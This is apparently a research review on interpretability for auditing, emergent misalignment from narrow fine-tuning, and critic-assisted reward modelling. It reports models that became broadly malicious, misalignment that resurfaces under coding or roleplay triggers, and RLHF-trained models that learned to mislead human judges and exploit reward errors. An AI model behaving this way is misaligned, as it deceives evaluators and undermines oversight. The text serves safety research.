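Nobody knows all of a released model's flaws, so a system card can't report what share of them interpretability found. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) included trials on model organisms, which have deliberately planted flaws, so auditors' findings can be checked against a known answer. But Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones.

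Showing that interpretability helps auditing would also require a comparison. Two teams could audit the same unreleased model with equal time and computing power, one with access to its internals and the other without, and then check each other's findings. In the cases above, interpretability was added to extensive behavioural testing, so it is unclear what the same effort spent on other methods would have found. The experiments by Apollo, AISI and peralice suggest that black-box methods could have found some of what interpretability did.

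Developers also choose which results to publish, and outsiders often lack the access to check them. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic. For its own tests, METR had ten business days of access through an interface that displayed the model's written reasoning. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

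It is also hard to trace how a finding affects a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low, but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each kind of risk and then decides by intuition. A developer could make interpretability's contribution easier to judge by stating in advance which internal findings would delay a release or change the training.

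## Correcting what a model learns from narrow training data by editing its internal features

If an assessment reveals a flaw, the developer still has to remove it. Interpretability would help more directly if developers could use it to control what a model learns. Training data usually fit more than one rule, and the model may learn one that nobody intended, which is called spurious generalisation. For example, if every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier trained to tell the professions apart can get every example right by detecting gender, and it will then misclassify male nurses. Developers usually fix this by adding examples that separate the two rules, but they may not have such examples or know that they need them.

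### Emergent misalignment

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow task can learn an unintended rule that is much broader than the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

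Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and one on the same insecure code but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone could not explain the misalignment. They suggested that a good assistant might write insecure code for a class, but that writing it unasked is a sign of bad intentions. The original data therefore fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the model partly learned the second rule.

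Later experiments weakened the contrast with the educational control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing, and almost never otherwise. When Nadaf trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the versions trained on educational data gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time and those trained on insecure data 1.8% to 5.2%, the reverse of the expected order.

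The rates are also hard to compare across studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that lost ability can be scored as misalignment in the usual tests.

### Removing features from a trained classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used the nurses and professors to test a method called SHIFT, which corrects a classifier without any examples that separate the two rules:

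1. Train the classifier on the biased data.
2. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect its answers.
3. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and mark the features that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors.

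| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means gender no longer affected the answer. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data would have.

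The autoencoder was essential to this result. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used individual neurons because people could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5%. The autoencoder result is a clear case of interpretability helping generalisation, but the unwanted rule was easy to recognise in this task. They also did not test how many labelled examples of male nurses would have achieved the same improvement.

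*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later automated SHIFT by having a language model or a probe, rather than a person, choose the features, and used it to score autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task with a method that needed fewer features and much less computing time, although researchers still identified the gender features by hand.

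### Blocking a direction during training

SHIFT edits a model that has already learned the wrong rule. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning to stop the model from learning it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations differ from the original's.
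2. Reduce these differences to a few main directions, or to features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Have a person or another model read the texts that activate each direction most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, removing the selected directions from its activations throughout.
5. Stop removing them when the model goes into use.

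For an activation vector h and an unwanted direction v of length 1, step 4 replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h·v = 3 and h′ = (0, 4). For several directions at right angles to each other, the formula becomes h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are the directions. Increasing the activation along v can't reduce the training loss, because the projection removes any increase before later layers can use it. The model therefore has to fit the data in some other way.

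Nadaf tested a related method on Qwen2.5-14B. The model read the same answers twice, once after instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once after instructions that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of unwanted directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

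However, the same removal stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. As Riché and colleagues note, setting the learning rate to zero would prevent emergent misalignment too. Nadaf's experiment is good evidence that the model needs these directions to become misaligned, but it doesn't show that blocking them can prevent unwanted learning while preserving useful learning.

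Riché and colleagues tested this separation in nine setups, each with training data that taught one wanted trait and one unwanted trait. In one, the data gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was meant to learn only to answer in French. On average, concept ablation retained less of the wanted trait than the best methods, suppressed less of the unwanted one, or both. Riché and colleagues derived the directions to ablate from separate data that showed only the unwanted trait, so the result may not apply exactly to the original method.

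### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Chen and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach with persona vectors, directions that represent traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. They compute the vector for malice like any steering direction, here by comparing the model's activations when it answers the same questions under an "evil" instruction and a "helpful" one. A developer can subtract the vector from a finished model's activations. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds it during fine-tuning:

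h′ = h + αe

where e is the persona vector and α sets the strength. The developer stops adding it once training ends.

Making a model more malicious during training can leave it less malicious afterwards because training changes only what it needs to change. As a simplified illustration, let t be the amount of malice that best fits the training data, α the amount that the vector supplies, and w the amount that training writes into the model's weights. Training minimises

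(w + α − t)²

which gives w = t − α. Without the vector, the weights acquire the full amount t. If the vector supplies exactly t, they acquire none, and if it supplies more, they move away from malice to compensate.

Real models follow this pattern only partly. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that displayed flattery or hallucination. This raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest preventative steering they tried lowered flattery to 28–76%, depending on the model, but hallucination only to 70–95%. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

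That test missed a large side effect on refusal. Steering with the hallucination vector reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4% in one model and from 91.2% to 6.3% in another. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, and steering may have mostly prevented this. But when Tang and colleagues used the flattery vector on Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on one benchmark (11.9%, up from 8.2%) and slightly less often on another. Each result came from a single run, so the small changes may be noise.

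### The features behind the misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated what changes inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in several subjects, and ranked the features by how much their activity increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

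The most influential of the ten features was active on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. They limited how strongly they added or subtracted it so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Their explanation is that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to fit a narrow set of bad answers.

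Wang and colleagues' main finding holds beyond one company's model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the same way returned them nearly to normal.

The most efficient fix that Wang and colleagues found was further fine-tuning, without using these features. After they fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Such quick recoveries may be partly superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that rapid re-alignment in their own experiments largely disappeared when they controlled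 for the length of the answers.

### Comparison with methods that do not look inside

A developer can also remove bad examples from the training data, mix in good ones, or use inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and omits it after training. It relies on the same idea as preventative steering, but an instruction, rather than a vector, supplies the unwanted trait. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning.

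Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of insecure code or bad legal, medical or security advice, and tuned each method's settings. The table gives averages over the four datasets. The middle column shows how often the model gave harmful answers in the subject it had trained on. They used this to check whether a method still let the model learn its task.

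| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Selected good data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Random good data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Penalty for changing the model's outputs | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
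| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |

Both methods that used good data added only 5% more examples. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than an aligned model. Choosing them this way requires access to the models' output probabilities but not their activations.

Steering and selected data prevented broad misalignment about equally well. Steering left the model more coherent, but it also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. That might be welcome when the narrow behaviour is bad advice, but steering could also block behaviour a developer wants. On harmless tasks, however, models trained with steering learned new arithmetic rules as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning, and they answered questions in Faroese more accurately (48.8% compared with 41.6%).

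The malice vector, however, interfered with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%, whereas good data and inoculation prompting did not hurt it. The vector probably spoiled so many of the model's own attempts that few successes were left to reinforce.

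Both of the best methods needed little compute. Computing a persona vector took less than one hour on a single GPU. Selecting good data required running several models over the candidate examples once, after which each training run took about 5% more compute. At roughly equal effort, using a persona vector did not clearly work better than selecting good data. Most scores came from single runs, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.0% means little.

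The two methods are also substitutes on this measure, although Kaczér and colleagues did not combine them. Selected data alone lowers misalignment by about 18 percentage points, but after steering, less than one point is left for selected data to remove.

Steering has a clearer advantage when an instruction can't produce the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases, in which a model could not yet write in a cipher, refused to produce hate speech, or followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three cases. However, their own method worked in all three without interpreting the model's activations. They trained a small set of extra weights on the unwanted trait, attached them while the model learned its task, and then discarded them. Averaged over the study's nine setups, the results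 were too uncertain to measure this method's lead over the best existing ones.

Other black-box methods may improve too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mixed a model's reports about itself into its training data. On GPT-4.1, this worked better than ordinary good data or inoculation prompting, although the highest dose increased the number of training examples by 50%.

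### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Comparing methods on standard questions may favour those that only hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when instructed to format its answers as a Python string, as in a coding task, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

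Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 good examples, the rate under the coding instruction was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model.

Inoculation prompting also left a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in a certain format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this behaviour once the instruction was removed, but restoring it brought the behaviour back in almost every answer. An instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought it back too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already reported that instructions about writing code, even secure code, could bring back misalignment in models trained on insecure code.

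Internal features might help to detect this hidden misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions and found that the toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the data was bad. The model gave no misaligned answers in their tests at that level, and misalignment appeared only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code were misaligned under the coding instruction. The feature may therefore have responded to a real tendency that the standard questions missed. However, the two teams used different mixtures, so confirming this would require measuring the feature and the hidden misalignment in the same models.

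It is less clear whether internal methods avoid leaving triggers. Users can't enter a persona vector in a chat, but a prompt that evokes malice might produce similar activations and have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering or concept ablation.

### Recognising what to remove

All these methods depend on someone recognising the unwanted concept. SHIFT needs a person to see that a feature represents gender, and building a persona vector starts with a description of a trait. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, show how this recognition can fail with harmless-looking false statements that contradict what a model believes. For each false fact, they wrote two datasets, one of which usually caused more misalignment. Content filters flagged almost nothing in either. Persona vectors detected the falsehood but gave similar readings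 for both datasets, so they could not identify the more harmful one.

Wang and colleagues began their search with questions that were known to reveal the misalignment. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might have become suspicious without knowing about the misalignment, but confirming that a feature matters would still require testing for the behaviour it causes.

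An unwanted concept can also be spread over several directions. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a satire feature did make it less accurate, so removing only one would leave some of the problem. Nadaf found that even the directions for the same reckless character typically differed by about 45 degrees between subjects, though they overlapped far more than random directions would. Removing more directions covers more of the concept but increases the risk of removing something the model needs for its task.

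Nadaf also found that timing matters. Three attempts to edit the directions out of the weights after training failed, and in one case the misalignment returned through the part of the model that the edit had cleared. A developer who discovers the unwanted concept only after training may therefore have to retrain the model.

Most of these tests used models with at most 70 billion parameters and flaws the researchers already knew about. Wang and colleagues studied a much more capable model, but used its features to diagnose and steer it after fine-tuning, not to prevent the misalignment during training. They also expect their approach to be harder to apply to a full training process, because they compared models before and after a short period of fine-tuning that left most internal features unchanged.

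## Critiques and stronger evaluators as a way to better reward models

If judges miss a flaw in an answer, the reward model trained on their verdicts learns to miss it too. Oversight researchers have therefore trained critics, which are models that point out flaws in other models' answers. Critics are supposed to help in four steps: the critic finds a flaw, the judge changes a verdict, the reward model learns from the better verdict, and the model trained on the reward model's scores improves. The evidence is good for the first two steps and much weaker for the last two.

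### Learning a reward from comparisons

People judge more consistently when they compare answers than when they mark each one separately, so developers usually collect comparisons. A judge sees a prompt x with two answers, y₁ and y₂, and chooses the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers y₁:

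P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen)))

This loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other answer and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

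A judge's mistakes enter the reward model's training data through the labels "chosen" and "rejected". If the judge picks an answer with a hidden error over a correct one, the loss falls when the reward model scores the flawed answer higher.

### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose that careful judges would prefer y₁ with probability p, but random slips reverse a fraction e of the labels. The preference in the data is then p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which rearranges to

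p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The errors shrink the margin between the answers by a factor of 1 − 2e. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the same happens in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

With n labels, chance shifts the observed share of votes for y₁ by about 1/(2√n). Detecting a smaller margin therefore takes more labels, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

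| Random label error | Labels needed, relative to perfect judges |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |

Cutting the label error rate from 30% to 20% reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so 10,000 labels with 20% error are as informative as 22,500 with 30% error. At 50% error, the labels contain no information. A developer who knows the error rate e can correct the loss for it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that divides by 1 − 2e. This correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information.

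Label error rates seem to vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer and 39.0% in HH-RLHF, both public datasets. If all these errors were random, HH-RLHF would need about 18 times as many labels as HelpSteer to be equally informative. But the paper notes that judges disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so extra checking would help most on those prompts, provided that a model's confidence can identify them.

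More labels don't correct errors that consistently favor the same kind of wrong answer. Suppose judges err 5% of the time on most comparisons, but in a fifth of them the wrong answer sounds more convincing and judges choose it 80% of the time. The overall error rate is only 20%, but in the deceptive fifth, more labels make the reward model settle on scoring the wrong answer about 1.4 points higher than the right one. Training then encourages more answers of this type. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a case in which bias in the preference data biases the reward and then shifts the trained model towards uncritical agreement with users.

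In this example, a critic that halved the errors on ordinary comparisons would lower the overall error to 18%, but the reward model would still prefer the wrong answer on deceptive comparisons. A critic that reduced the error on deceptive comparisons from 80% to 40% would make the reward model prefer the right answer there. A critic's value therefore depends on which errors it prevents as well as how many.

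### Finding flaws and changing verdicts

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the first step on summaries of stories and articles. They trained language models on critiques written by people, then asked other people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and took about the same time.

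People who see many criticisms may accept false ones. To check this, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 71% of the assisted readers'. The share of false criticisms therefore barely rose, although their number must have risen because the total did.

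The critiques also lowered people's average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But a reward model learns from comparisons, and a critic that lowers both answers' ratings equally doesn't change how they compare. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task and found it harder to work with.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, studied critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On bugs that ChatGPT had made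 itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

The flaws a critic invents can cancel the benefit of the real ones it finds. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and a judge misses 40% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, for an overall error of 25%. A critic that halves the misses but raises wrongful rejections to 30% leaves the overall error at 25%. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between missed and invented flaws with a search procedure, but they did not know which balance would be best for training.

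"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" gives its most direct evidence that critiques change people's ratings in a test on ChatGPT training data. One person had already rated these answers "flawless", and most were unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The gap probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment, because CriticGPT's reports determined which answers were reviewed, and those answers may have been worse to begin with. Picking out worse answers for review is still useful for cleaning a dataset, though.

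McAleese and colleagues did not compare models trained on judgments made with and without the critic. They wrote that this would be the ideal test but was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better trained model, and warned that the assumption could fail if critics introduced consistent biases of their own.

### Reward models that write a critique before scoring

Most evidence on the third step comes from a different design, in which the reward model writes its own critique. An ordinary reward model reads the prompt and answer once and produces a score. A critique-writing model first describes what is right and wrong with the answer, which gives it more computation before it produces a score. The critique can help the model make better use of the human labels, but it doesn't correct them.

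Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained such models in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a language model to imitate critiques from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-405B.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write new critiques of all the training answers.
3. Train it to score the answers after reading its own critiques.

The models were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They picked the better answer more often than ordinary reward models did, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points with 70 billion.

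When the researchers skipped the second stage and trained the reward models to score answers using the stronger model's critiques, the reward models were much worse at choosing answers. In use, a reward model has only its own critiques to work from, and these differ from the stronger model's.

Part of the gain may come from copying the stronger model, since the ordinary reward models could learn from it only through its preferences. The same model also supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers, so the experiment could not have revealed any blind spots it has.

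Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison at the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Their reward model first writes principles for judging the particular question, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its scores identify the best answer. The researchers trained the alternatives from the same 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, with all compatible training data. The table gives percentages on four sets of tests, the third of which uses questions with verifiable answers.

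| Reward model | RewardBench | Human preferences | Verifiable answers | RMB benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique, then score (Ankner and colleagues' method) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Principles, critique and score | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| The same, with 32 filtered votes | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

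On average, adding a critique made almost no difference, and adding principles as well gained little more than one point. The larger gain came from running the model 32 times, discarding the half of the judgments that looked least reliable, and adding up the remaining scores. An ordinary reward model can't benefit from repetition because it gives the same score every time. However, the filter was a reward model that produced only a score, so critiques don't account for all of the gain.

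The score-only model also won by at least 3.5 points on questions with verifiable answers. Critiques should help most there, since a critic can point to a definite error. This result makes it hard to claim that writing critiques improves reward models in general.

Later work has examined the critiques themselves. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could make a critic's feedback more helpful for revising answers without much improving its ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A reward model needs that ability, so the paper trains the two skills in separate stages. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests whether a critique gives the same reasons as human judges. An AI model turns the human feedback into a checklist of reasons and matches them to the claims in the critique. The score is 2M/(a + h), where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims, and h is the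 number of human reasons. A critique with seven claims that fully matches three of five human reasons scores 6/12, or 0.5. This can expose a reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, although the score depends on the model that does the matching.

### Accuracy and the trained model

In best-of-N, developers generate N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. Ankner and colleagues did this with 16 answers. Critique-writing reward models raised the rate at which the chosen answer beat a reference model's answer, compared with ordinary reward models, by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. These gains are much smaller than those on RewardBench, where the larger model gained more than the smaller one.

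*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' scores on a harder benchmark with their results in use. In most of the benchmark's categories, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. Low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models.

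Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results, mainly when they were built from a different starting model than the language model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how this can happen. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the answers the language model tends to give.

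In an invented example, a language model gives three answers equally often, and the third is the best and the first the worst. Two reward models score them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reward model | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.13 |

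Reward model A gives the answers almost the same score, so the language model learns very slowly. With B, it quickly stops giving the worst answer, but eventually favors the middle answer over the best one. Multiplying A's scores by a large number would help in this small example. It doesn't work if A uses the rest of its scale for answers that the language model almost never gives, because those scores would grow too and make training unstable.

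Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a strong reward model standing in for human preferences. They built one reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to different answers, and trained five others on preference data in the usual way. The table shows three of the six reward models.

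| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, early improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with low variance. Variance and accuracy combined predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

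Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall, as the language model learns to exploit the errors. Accuracy is also what matters in best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits Malik and colleagues' findings of a strong correlation for best-of-N and a plateau in reinforcement learning.

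A critique could increase the variance in rewards by finding an error in one of two answers that had looked equally good. But scores from 1 to 10 also produce ties, which give the language model nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues' repeated voting should reduce ties, because the sum of many scores can take many more values. They left using their reward model in reinforcement learning to future work.

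*RRC* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with two reward models, an ordinary one and one that gives its verdicts in words, both trained from the same small model on the same labels. The verbal one ranked answers much better, but most of its advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes this to the verbal model learning to compare answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. Developers usually take that score from the probability of a verdict word. This mismatch may be easier to fix than a bad critic, and the paper proposes building the reward from rankings instead.

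### Blind spots and persuasive answers

A critic adds little if it misses the same flaws as the judge, just as Dung and Mai's layered protections add little if they fail together.

Current critics often share an origin with the model they criticise. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write both summaries and critiques, so that the critic would have whatever knowledge the summariser had of its own mistakes. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the same study started from the same checkpoint. A shared origin doesn't help with mistakes that neither model can detect. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained language models best when the two shared a lineage, but this probably also makes shared blind spots more likely. Developers could avoid this conflict by using a reward model from the same lineage as the language model and giving human judges a critic from a different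 lineage.

Training can also teach models to exploit their judges' blind spots. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers.

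| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests as reward | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less.

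These numbers are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. Wen and colleagues had told them that they had truncated the reward models' inputs intentionally, as part of a realistic setup, but Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper never mentioned this. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

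Because of this dispute, the size of the effect is unknown. If training does produce persuasive errors, judges will most need a critic's help with those errors, which have been selected to fool people. The closest test is Saunders and colleagues' experiment with misleading summaries, in which readers missed more than half of the planted flaws even with help. People wrote those flaws to mislead readers, but a language model in training would keep adapting to whatever the critic missed.

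### Whether better critiques only reflect better models

More capable models write better critiques, so progress on critics could simply be general progress in AI. Some scores on oversight tests rise with capability in the same way. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models gave more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from different models to a reward model's training data. When the reward model was built from a small model, critiques from the weakest critic lowered three of five test scores, while critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised all five.

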